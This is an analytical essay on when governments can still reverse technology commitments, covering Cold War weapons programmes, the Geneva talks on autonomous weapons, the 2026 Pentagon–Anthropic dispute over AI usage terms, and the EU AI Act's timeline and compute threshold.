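Two of the programmes the government ended had working products, so a working product was not enough to save a programme. Competition from a rival was not enough either, since the Soviet defences around Moscow were well known. All three programmes had substitutes, and no military service depended on any of them for its budget, careers or way of fighting. The Air Corps, by contrast, had based its case for independence on the bomber, and by 1970 Air Force officers were counting on MIRVs to modernise their missiles.

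Perhaps no service organised itself around these weapons because they were bad. That explains much about the aircraft and Safeguard, but less about the biological weapons, which had worked in trials. It also doesn't explain why the Air Corps held on to the unescorted bomber for ten years after the exercise at Fort Knox had cast doubt on it.

The aircraft's history is better evidence, because its performance was poor throughout. The National Security Council cancelled it in 1953 after seven years of work, but the decision did not last because the Air Force still wanted an intercontinental bomber and had nothing else that promised unlimited range. Kennedy cancelled it for good, although the government had spent far more by then, because missiles could do the job and the Joint Chiefs could not say what else the aircraft was for. Past spending seems to be a weak barrier to stopping a programme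 unless an organization depends on what the money bought.

Civilian reactors support the same conclusion. Suppliers lost about $1 billion on the turnkey plants, roughly what the government spent on the aircraft, but the plants created customers who then ordered more at full price. The aircraft had contractors and supporters in Congress but no customers. Spinardi makes a similar point about Safeguard, drawing on William Walker's study of nuclear reprocessing in Britain. Walker found that a government project becomes hard to end when contracts or international agreements bind the parties to it. Safeguard had no such contracts, and the one international agreement that concerned it stopped it from growing.

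In each case the window was still open for a president or for Congress when they acted, though most of the money had gone.

| Date | Nuclear aircraft | Biological weapons | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commitment | May 1946, the first study contract | 1943, the opening of Fort Detrick | 1963, the Nike-X programme; September 1967 for deployment |
| First warning | March 1953, the Air Force's scientific advisers | 1967 at the latest, the scientists' petition; the Geneva Protocol had banned use in 1925 | 1964, the Pentagon study of what defence would cost |
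| Closing | Not reached by 1961 | Not reached by 1969 | Not reached by 1975 |
| Reversal | March 1961, after $1,040 million | November 1969; destroying the stocks took about three years | October 1975 to February 1976, after more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars |

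## Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks, 2013 to 2026

Autonomous weapons are a harder case than the United States' nuclear aircraft, germ weapons and Safeguard, which it could end by its own decision and which no armed service depended on. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2013, under a rule that lets any one country block an agreement. Meanwhile, several armies have come to rely on drones that are close to choosing their own targets. On 21 November 2026, the governments gave themselves two more years to write an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

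### Where the line lies

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its user chooses an area and a kind of target and leaves the rest to sensors and software, whereas the user of an ordinary guided missile picks the target before firing. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the late 1980s, is a simple example. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area, searches only for enemy radar signals, and crashes into the radars it finds.

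The *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva, contains much the same definition. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics of a similar American definition object that it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition, which counted only weapons that nobody can switch off and that learn to exceed human expectations. No army owns such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would not cover any existing weapon.

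The hardest cases lie between a remote-controlled drone and a Harpy. If a pilot marks a tank on a screen and the software tracks it for the last few hundred metres, most definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude the drone because a human chose the target. If the pilot tells the software to attack any tank within a five-kilometre square, most definitions include it. The same drone may be able to do both, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that some loitering munitions already switch between the two modes.

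Delegates in Geneva have therefore argued mostly about how much control a human must keep. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that, at a meeting before the March 2026 session, one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and every system that does not allow meaningful human control.

### Talks and deployment

| Years | Talks | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | None | Israel fields the Harpy |
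| 2013–2016 | Governments take up the subject; experts meet three times | Azerbaijan uses Israeli loitering munitions against Armenian forces |
| 2019–2021 | Eleven non-binding principles; a review conference agrees only to keep talking | Turkish Kargu-2 drones pursue fighters in Libya |
| 2022–2024 | Governments ask the expert group for "elements of an instrument" | Russia and Ukraine both use AI-assisted drones; the Pentagon starts Replicator |
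| 2025–2026 | Support for negotiations grows, and the November conference fails to start them | Ukraine receives AI guidance kits by the thousand; the Pentagon creates an Autonomous Warfare Command |

The roboticist Noel Sharkey called for international rules in 2007, and human rights groups demanded a ban in November 2012. In 2013 governments brought the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols restricting particular weapons. Its members held three expert meetings between 2014 and 2016, then set up the expert group and have reconvened it every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

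In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the laws of war apply in full to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for their use because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles do not specify how much control a human must have, which is why countries that otherwise disagreed could accept them.

In December 2021 a review conference agreed merely to continue discussions, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* blamed Russia and the United States. Two years later the members told the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025), which left open whether it would be a treaty. The group was to finish preferably by the end of 2025, according to a chair's briefing published by the Dutch government.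 It adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to its chair (United Nations, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the result significantly watered down.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, and governments missed that deadline too.

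Radio jamming has done more than anything else to encourage autonomy on the battlefield. A pilot who loses the video link in the last few hundred metres usually misses. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that software able to finish the attack alone raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. Bondar also estimated that only about 10,000 of the roughly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI guidance. In July 2025 the company Auterion agreed to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year, under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical cable, which keeps the pilot in control despite jamming but limits the drone's range.

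Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* reports that both sides have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack. Accounts of how many weapons are already autonomous differ mainly because they use different definitions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues include any system in which AI advises on lethal force. They list 26 such systems, of which 14 were in use by 2024, in seven countries. A stricter definition includes only weapons that can strike independently. Activists told ABC News that drones of this kind had appeared in a few instances but had not been widely rolled out. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) likewise reports that humans remain in control for now. It is also uncertain whether the Kargu-2 drone attacked autonomously in Libya. A UN panel reported in 2021 that it could attack without a link to its operator, but did not establish that it had done so.

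The American programme has grown despite an early failure. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years at about $500 million a year, but it fielded only hundreds in that time. Its 2026 budget request still included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, many of them unarmed or remotely piloted. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban any class of weapon. The Autonomous Warfare Command followed in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*). Its officers' budgets and careers will depend on these weapons, which was never true of the nuclear aircraft.

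Russia has used its Lancet loitering munition widely in Ukraine, reportedly with software that can find targets on its own. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 2,700 of the larger Geran-2 a month in 2025, but most of those fly to coordinates entered before launch. China publishes no budget for autonomous weapons. By 2024 its companies had demonstrated an aircraft that releases swarms of small drones and an unmanned patrol ship.

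### How one country can stop 128

The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) explains that the CCW, unlike many international bodies, cannot put a disputed agenda or text to a majority vote. The newsletter comes from Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so its judgements are partisan, but its account of the week largely matches the news agencies'.

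The consensus rule applies to procedure as well as substance. On 12 and 13 November 2026 two annual CCW meetings ended without adopting agendas, because Russia wanted to restrict when observers could speak. Its main target was the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The following Monday Russia blocked the agenda of the review conference too, and delegates continued in informal sessions.

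Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed a draft mandate for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version on 23 October, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Its wording weakened during the conference, according to the reconstruction in Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

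| When | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| 23 October, Schialer's draft | Negotiate a treaty, with a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
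| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions |

The expert group will now work through 2027 and 2028, again by consensus, so any member can block the next text as well.

Reports differ on who was responsible. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian, cites Russian objections. Løvold and Jurist also name the United States. By Løvold's account, Russia refused the word "negotiate" on the last night. Earlier in the week, the United States had proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument". Russia's refusal on the last night seems to have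 decided the final wording, but it is unknown whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock text.

The size of the majority also depends on the question. In November 2025 Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 46 states ready to negotiate on the expert group's draft (*Will states take the next step in 2026?*), and by August 2026 it counted more than 70 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Midway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, while the Guardian reported more than 100. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN committee for a resolution calling on the CCW to move to negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding. Only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey evidently objected more to a binding instrument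 than to negotiations.

### What the two sides argue

Russia maintains that the laws of war already govern these weapons and that any new rules must respect countries' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. American delegations have also argued over the years that automated targeting could spare civilians by being more accurate, and that a treaty would be premature, which makes the early uncertainty in Collingridge's dilemma a reason to wait.

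Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing laws rely on a person weighing each attack. A commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians and judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, which is difficult if nobody can predict what the software will attack. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told NPR that the commander remains accountable because a machine cannot be. She also said that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral red line, however good the technology becomes. In a statement, the ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

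Russia is right that existing law applies, and both sides accepted this in 2019. But the law doesn't settle whether a commander who programs a search area an hour before the attack exercises enough judgement, and only new rules or years of practice will settle it. The casualty figures that supporters cite are weaker evidence. NPR reports a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but people were flying those drones, so the figure shows the harm cheap drones do under human control.

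### A ban and limits are different windows

A ban on every weapon that attacks without further human action was already unachievable when the talks began. Warships carried automatic guns to shoot down incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to decide whether to fire, and Israel had the Harpy, a drone that finds and attacks radars on its own. The countries and campaigners pressing for a treaty mostly want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

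For the United States, Russia and Israel, the window for a narrower ban on AI weapons that choose their own targets has probably closed too, although few such weapons are in use. A ban would require them to scrap little equipment, since autonomy may be only a software setting, but they would lose a way to counter jamming and could not be sure that a rival had given it up as well. A MIRV needed flight tests that foreign radars could watch, but a drone that chooses its targets looks the same as one that does not. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, adds that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build such weapons. For the many states that own none, the window is still open, though a ban among them alone would not bind the main users.

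Limits on use are easier to accept because an army can keep the weapon. The CCW's 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, for example, restricts dropping them from the air on places where civilians are concentrated, but does not ban the weapons. A similar rule could keep autonomous weapons out of towns or forbid them to attack people. Investigators could check either rule to some extent from where the wreckage fell and who died. They would find it much harder to establish whether a human chose the target, because the evidence would be in the attacking army's own records.

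The limit on attacking people will probably be the first to become hard to follow. Pilots in Ukraine already use small drones to hunt individual soldiers, and once software does this on a large scale, armies that use it would have to change how they fight to comply. A rule about towns would probably require smaller changes.

Earlier bans succeeded both before and after a weapon had spread. In 1995 the CCW prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. China had offered one for sale, and the United States cancelled its own blinding laser that autumn. Armies lost little because the protocol still allowed laser rangefinders and target markers. Armies had used anti-personnel landmines for decades when CCW members failed to agree on a ban in 1996. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the CCW, and 122 signed a treaty fourteen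 months later.

The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the landmine treaty, and Burkhalter (2026) notes that several countries have recently withdrawn. They include Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which all border Russia. This suggests that such a ban lasts until a member feels it needs the weapon. The secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged governments to prepare a similar process for AI weapons outside the CCW. That would avoid the veto, but the treaty would again influence the main military powers only through public pressure and other countries' example.

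| Date | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|
| First commitment | 1980s, with the Harpy; August 2023, with Replicator, for buying autonomous systems in the thousands |
| First warning | 2007, Sharkey's call for international rules; November 2012 for a ban |
| Closing | Before 2013 for a ban on all of them; probably by 2026, for the main military powers, for a ban on AI weapons that choose their own targets; still open for limits on targets, places and human control, with the next decision due in 2028 |
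| Reversal | None so far |

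## Commercial AI models in the US military, 2025 to 2026

While diplomats in Geneva debated how much control humans must keep over autonomous weapons, the Pentagon was arguing about the same issue with Anthropic. The US military used Anthropic's general-purpose AI models, called Claude, on its classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted those limits dropped, and when the company refused, the government banned its products in early 2026. By September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work to other companies' models.

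The US military changed suppliers quickly, but an army that adopts AI can find it hard to change the terms on which companies sell their models, or the habits of staff who use those models to plan and choose targets.

### Contracts and classified networks

The Pentagon began buying AI for targeting from technology companies in 2017, through a programme called Project Maven. Toh and Mullins recount in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that Google, the programme's main partner, withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. The data company Palantir soon took over the contract. The programme's main product is the Maven Smart System, a platform that gathers data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web and recommends targets. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military.

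At first Maven relied mainly on computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. General-purpose models, which can also read reports, write and plan, came later. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's models were the first general-purpose models on classified military networks, and Maven came to include Claude.

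*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports one intelligence official's figures for the effect of AI on target processing. Computer vision raised the number of targets that staffs processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and Claude raised it to 5,000. These figures measure speed, not accuracy.

### The memo of 9 January 2026

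In a strategy memo from what the administration calls the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and set deadlines for most of the main orders.

| Order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Every service chief and combatant commander names an officer to lead AI integration | 30 days (8 February) |
| The Pentagon's AI office sets benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a test for buying | 90 days (9 April) |
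| Every contract for AI services includes "any lawful use" terms | 180 days (8 July) |
| Seven leading AI projects give their first demonstrations | Six months (9 July) |
| The newest commercial models reach military users | Within 30 days of each public release |

Hegseth also told programme managers to insist on modular interfaces, so that another company could replace a component without the main contractor's help. Military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI would face a budget review. A board that met monthly could waive any rule not required by statute. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning those of models that do not behave as people intend.

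"Any lawful use" means that the military may use a model for anything the law permits, and that the supplier may not add limits of its own. Pentagon policy bans no class of weapon, so a supplier's terms could be stricter than the government's own rules until the new clause prevented this. The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom decline a request, according to records that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

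### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. At the end of June 2026, a court released his emails with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The emails show Amodei refusing to drop Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon asking for "all lawful uses", according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*.

Michael argued that no private company should write the rules for the American military. The Pentagon also feared that a model might refuse a task during an operation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

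The government and the company both had a reasonable case. Elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights, and a commander can hardly plan an operation that relies on a tool whose maker may object halfway through. But suppliers may ordinarily decline to sell a product for a use they consider unsafe, and a model's maker is well placed to know how often it fails. The dispute required at most ending the contract, but the government went much further.

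On 27 February and 3 March 2026 President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", told every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. Hegseth based the label on two laws. One, passed in 2018, covers the risk that someone might sabotage or otherwise manipulate the information technology that agencies buy, and requires a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

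### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the 2018 law sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the label and Trump's ban on 26 March, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported. In her final ruling on 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin called the government's evidence "slim" and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views and denied it due process. MeriTalk noted that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

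On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the label under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions on regulating AI.

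The two rulings can largely stand together. Lin struck down the label under the other law, the government-wide ban, and the ban on contractors' unrelated business. The appeals court let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. The judges disagree about motive, since Lin saw punishment for speech and the majority saw a failed negotiation.

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply chain risk. If the ruling stands, a company that openly insists on limits could receive a label that Congress defined in terms of sabotage and manipulation. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C.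 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### How long it took to replace Claude

On 10 September Michael said that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and would move the rest by the end of the month, according to *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal. The work on Maven had moved "months ago". Reaching 90% took about six and a half months from the ban. For comparison, a utility that wanted a different kind of reactor in the 1960s needed about six years to build one.

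Toh and Mullins doubt that the Pentagon has found an adequate replacement. They link two press reports that the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, but both date from March, only weeks after the ban. Michael's figure is more recent, though it comes from the official who led the Pentagon's side of the dispute. It also measures only how much work has moved, not what the move cost or whether the new models do the work as well.

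The Pentagon could move quickly because it had other suppliers. It already had contracts with three of Anthropic's rivals, and then made new deals with companies including OpenAI and Google. Maven could also run models from more than one company. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September officials were describing early use of models adapted for the military.

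Google's withdrawal from Maven in 2018 had a similar result, as Palantir and other companies took over and the programme grew. In both disputes, a supplier's refusal changed who did the work but did not stop it. A supplier can steer military use through its own terms only while the buyer has no alternative. For Anthropic, that window lasted at most as long as Claude was the only such model on the classified networks.

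### Expertise and control

Governments want both the expertise of AI companies and control over how they use it. Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that no government can have as much as it wants of both. Companies innovate fastest when officials leave them alone, but they may then decline to build what the state wants, or may use a technology in ways it opposes. Strict rules give the state more control but less benefit from the companies' expertise.

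In this theory, whether a government controls companies or leaves them free depends on two pressures. Rapid technical change favours leaving them free, because officials cannot keep up with the companies, while strong rivalry with other states favours control. Johansen and Kruck trace four combinations of these pressures in American policy on autonomous weapons.

| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
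|---|---|---|
| Moderate technical change | Government and companies build expertise together (1990s) | Government tries to build its own expertise (mid to late 2010s) |
| Rapid technical change | Voluntary guidelines and little oversight (2000s to mid-2010s) | Binding rules with sanctions (early 2020s) |

Military spending is one measure of rivalry. The United States spent about seven times as much as China on its military in 2010, but only 3.7 times as much in 2015. Measures of technical change include patents and the computing power that companies use to train models.

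The dispute with Anthropic fits the last combination. The Pentagon made a contract term compulsory and punished Anthropic for refusing it, and so lost the supplier whose models had reached its classified networks first. The January memo fits less well, because Hegseth tightened control over the terms of use while telling officials to waive rules that delayed new models. Johansen and Kruck based the theory on four periods in one country, and they knew how each period had ended when they drew the boundaries between them.

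They claim that none of these arrangements lasts. Each leaves officials unhappy about what they gave up, and another reform follows. The periods in the table lasted between about five and fifteen years. If the pattern continues, a later administration will probably reopen the terms of 2026.

### Do early choices harden?

Morgan Plummer, a former defence official at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned in a series for the website War on the Rocks that "Early decisions tend to harden quickly" and that a single year's defence bill would set the direction of military AI for a quarter of a century. The opening essay, *Four AI Policy Choices Policymakers Can’t Afford to Get Wrong* (Plummer, 2025), gives dependence on AI companies as one example. The American government controlled all production of the first nuclear weapons, but it buys its AI from a handful of companies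 whose interests may differ from its own. Less than five months later, the dispute with Anthropic showed that those interests did differ. However, the speed with which Anthropic was replaced weakens the concern about dependence, at least on any single maker of models.

Steckler's study gives a different reason to doubt that much has become hard to change: the military has adopted little AI. Most of its AI systems are narrow tools that help people process data. Steckler groups the obstacles to wider use into eight kinds: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration and oversight. An official who ran an Army AI project said in 2024 that the service's data was scattered and unlabelled. The Army also took twelve years to make a simpler change, replacing its fitness test.

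But one of Steckler's own cases shows a mistake becoming hard to reverse. In 2014 the Army began to pair Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow. The pairing soon proved to be of little use, and some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. The Army still kept the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Officers earned promotion by persisting and reporting success, and junior leaders had few ways to report failure. Steckler served in a squadron that the Army named its best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The study concludes that the military resists new methods and then clings to the ones it adopts.

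Plummer's later essay in the same series, *The Case for Caution* (2025), argues for moving slowly. In the 1950s the Army reorganised itself into "Pentomic" battle groups designed for nuclear battlefields. The groups proved too small for prolonged fighting, and the experiment weakened the Army for nearly a decade. In the 2000s the Army spent tens of billions of dollars on Future Combat Systems, a plan for automated formations whose technology never matured. Plummer advised using AI now for intelligence, logistics, training and administration, and putting off any reorganisation around it.

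Both examples weaken the claim that early decisions last for decades, since the Army abandoned the Pentomic groups and Future Combat Systems. They support the more modest claim that a wrong choice about organisation sets an army back about ten years or tens of billions of dollars.

Slow adoption also protects some areas better than others. Autonomous drones need parts, factories and new tactics, and Steckler expects them to spread slowly. Targeting software needs far less, and the military was using it on a large scale in the 2026 war with Iran, when American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Caution did not last as policy either. Eighteen days after Plummer's call for caution was published, Hegseth ordered the services to redesign their work around AI.

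### What it would take to undo each commitment

The Pentagon has shown it can replace a model's maker within months. Replacing Palantir would probably take longer, because the company owns the platform where staffs work and the military's data accumulates. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain such data systems, though they accept that this would be expensive and inefficient at first. Hegseth's order on modular interfaces would make switching suppliers cheaper if programme managers enforce it.

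The government could change the terms of use for little money. A new secretary could drop the "any lawful use" clause as quickly as Hegseth imposed it, but would have to accept that a supplier might sometimes refuse. A single company has much less power to change the terms. As in Arthur's model, each company that accepts the clause makes it harder for the next to refuse, because the Pentagon has another alternative. If all four companies had insisted on Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, go without the models or build its own, which Plummer thinks it lacks the talent, infrastructure and money to do. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity.

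Congress could act more directly. Because the clause makes the law the only limit, a statute banning a particular use would restrict every contract at once, without negotiation with suppliers.

The habits of planning and targeting staffs are likely to become the hardest to change. By the official's figures, staffs using only computer vision could process 1,000 targets a day, while American forces struck about 340 a day in Iran. On average, then, the military could have given up Claude without slowing its strikes, although the opening days of a war may require a faster pace. Returning to the old methods, which produced fewer than 100 targets a day, would have slowed the strikes.

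Going back will get harder as people who know the older methods leave. The Pentagon lost about 8% of its civilian workforce in 2025. Hegseth's rule on exercises gives commanders a budgetary reason to train with AI, and the new integration officer jobs could become the kind of career path that Rosen thought brings a new way of fighting into the senior ranks. Plummer proposed keeping every AI system out of the chain of decisions that leads to a strike until independent testers have tried to break it. That would be easier to require now than after staffs have reorganised around the software.

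| Date | Dependence on one supplier | Terms of use | How staffs plan and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commitment | By July 2025, the four contracts | January 2026, the order for "any lawful use" terms | 2017, Project Maven; January 2026 for the order to build AI into planning and exercises |
| First warning | October 2025 at the latest, Plummer's first essay | By February 2026, Anthropic's refusal | 2018, the protest by Google's employees |
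| Closing | Still open for models; less certain for Palantir's platform | Still open for Congress and the Pentagon; closed for a single supplier once the Pentagon had alternatives | Still open, but probably the first to close |
| Reversal | March to September 2026, from Anthropic to its rivals; Anthropic puts its own loss at billions of dollars | None so far | None so far |

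## Acting early: the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

Governments in Geneva and Washington argued about limits on military AI after armies had begun to use it. The European Union tried to set rules for civilian AI much earlier. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act therefore illustrates the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, the drawback of steering a technology before anyone understands it well. By December 2026 the EU had rewritten parts of the Act, postponed others and begun to enforce the rules it had added last.

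### A law about uses

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* describes the resulting categories. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). It classes other uses as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, marking exams and scoring people for loans. Makers of AI for these uses must control the risks, keep records and allow human oversight. Most other AI is subject to few or no requirements.

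This suited the AI of 2021, when most systems on sale did one job. A regulator could ask how accurately and fairly a recruitment tool ranked CVs. But a general-purpose model can screen a CV, write a poem or find a flaw in software, so regulators can't classify it by a single use. Such models already existed in 2021, though OpenAI still gave only selected developers access to GPT-3.

The Council, made up of national ministers, agreed its version of the law in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release. That text mentioned general-purpose systems but left the details for later. Parliament's version of June 2023 was the first to put specific duties on the makers of general-purpose models. That autumn France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and proposed codes of conduct instead.

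Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Every maker of a general-purpose model would have to document it and respect copyright law. Makers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, would also have to test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

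### How long each part took

The table shows the number of years from the first official text containing a rule to the day regulators could, or will be able to, enforce it. The dates for the later stages come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

| Part of the Act | First official text | Enforceable from | Lead time | What changed in AI meanwhile |
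|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans such as social scoring | April 2021 | August 2026 (in force from February 2025) | 5.3 years | From GPT-3 to agents that work for hours unattended |
| Duties on general-purpose models | June 2023 | August 2026 (in force from August 2025) | 3.1 years | From chatbots to agents |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | April 2021 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 6.6 years | Still under way |
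| High-risk AI inside regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 7.3 years | Still under way |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | March 2026 | December 2026 | 0.7 years | Little |

The computing power used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. At that rate, it grew 80- to 150-fold between Parliament's first text on models and the date the Commission could begin enforcing the resulting rules.

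The model rules still came sooner than they would have without the 2021 proposal. The Act took 3.3 years from proposal to entry into force. A separate law on models, first drafted in June 2023 and moving at the same speed, would have entered into force in autumn 2026 and become enforceable two years later. Adding the rules to an existing bill therefore saved about two years. A short law on models alone might have passed faster, since the 2026 ban on sexual images took only eight months. But that ban had few opponents, while three of the EU's largest governments opposed the model rules.

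### Why the threshold is 10²⁵

The Act's basic test for systemic risk is whether a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but in 2023 there was no agreed way to measure that. The negotiators therefore added a presumption that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). Models trained with more computation had generally been more capable. A developer can calculate the figure in advance, and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran.

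The Act does not explain why the threshold is 10²⁵ rather than ten times higher or lower. The threshold separated the leading models from the rest at the time, since the Commission said it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The United States had chosen 10²⁶ for its own reporting rule that October.

A fixed threshold like this goes out of date because training runs get bigger and because developers learn to get more from the same computation. The largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year, or 40- to 70-fold between the 2023 deal and August 2026. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, as outside estimates suggest, the threshold had fallen to around 1% of the largest run by then, and it covered many models far behind the leaders. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the gain from using computation better was about threefold a year, or 18-fold over the same period. By that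 estimate, the threshold also came to leave out some models that would have alarmed the people who chose it, since a model trained just under it in August 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2023, which was more than anyone had used at the time.

The threshold also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer a question. Since late 2024, developers have improved results considerably by using more computation for each answer.

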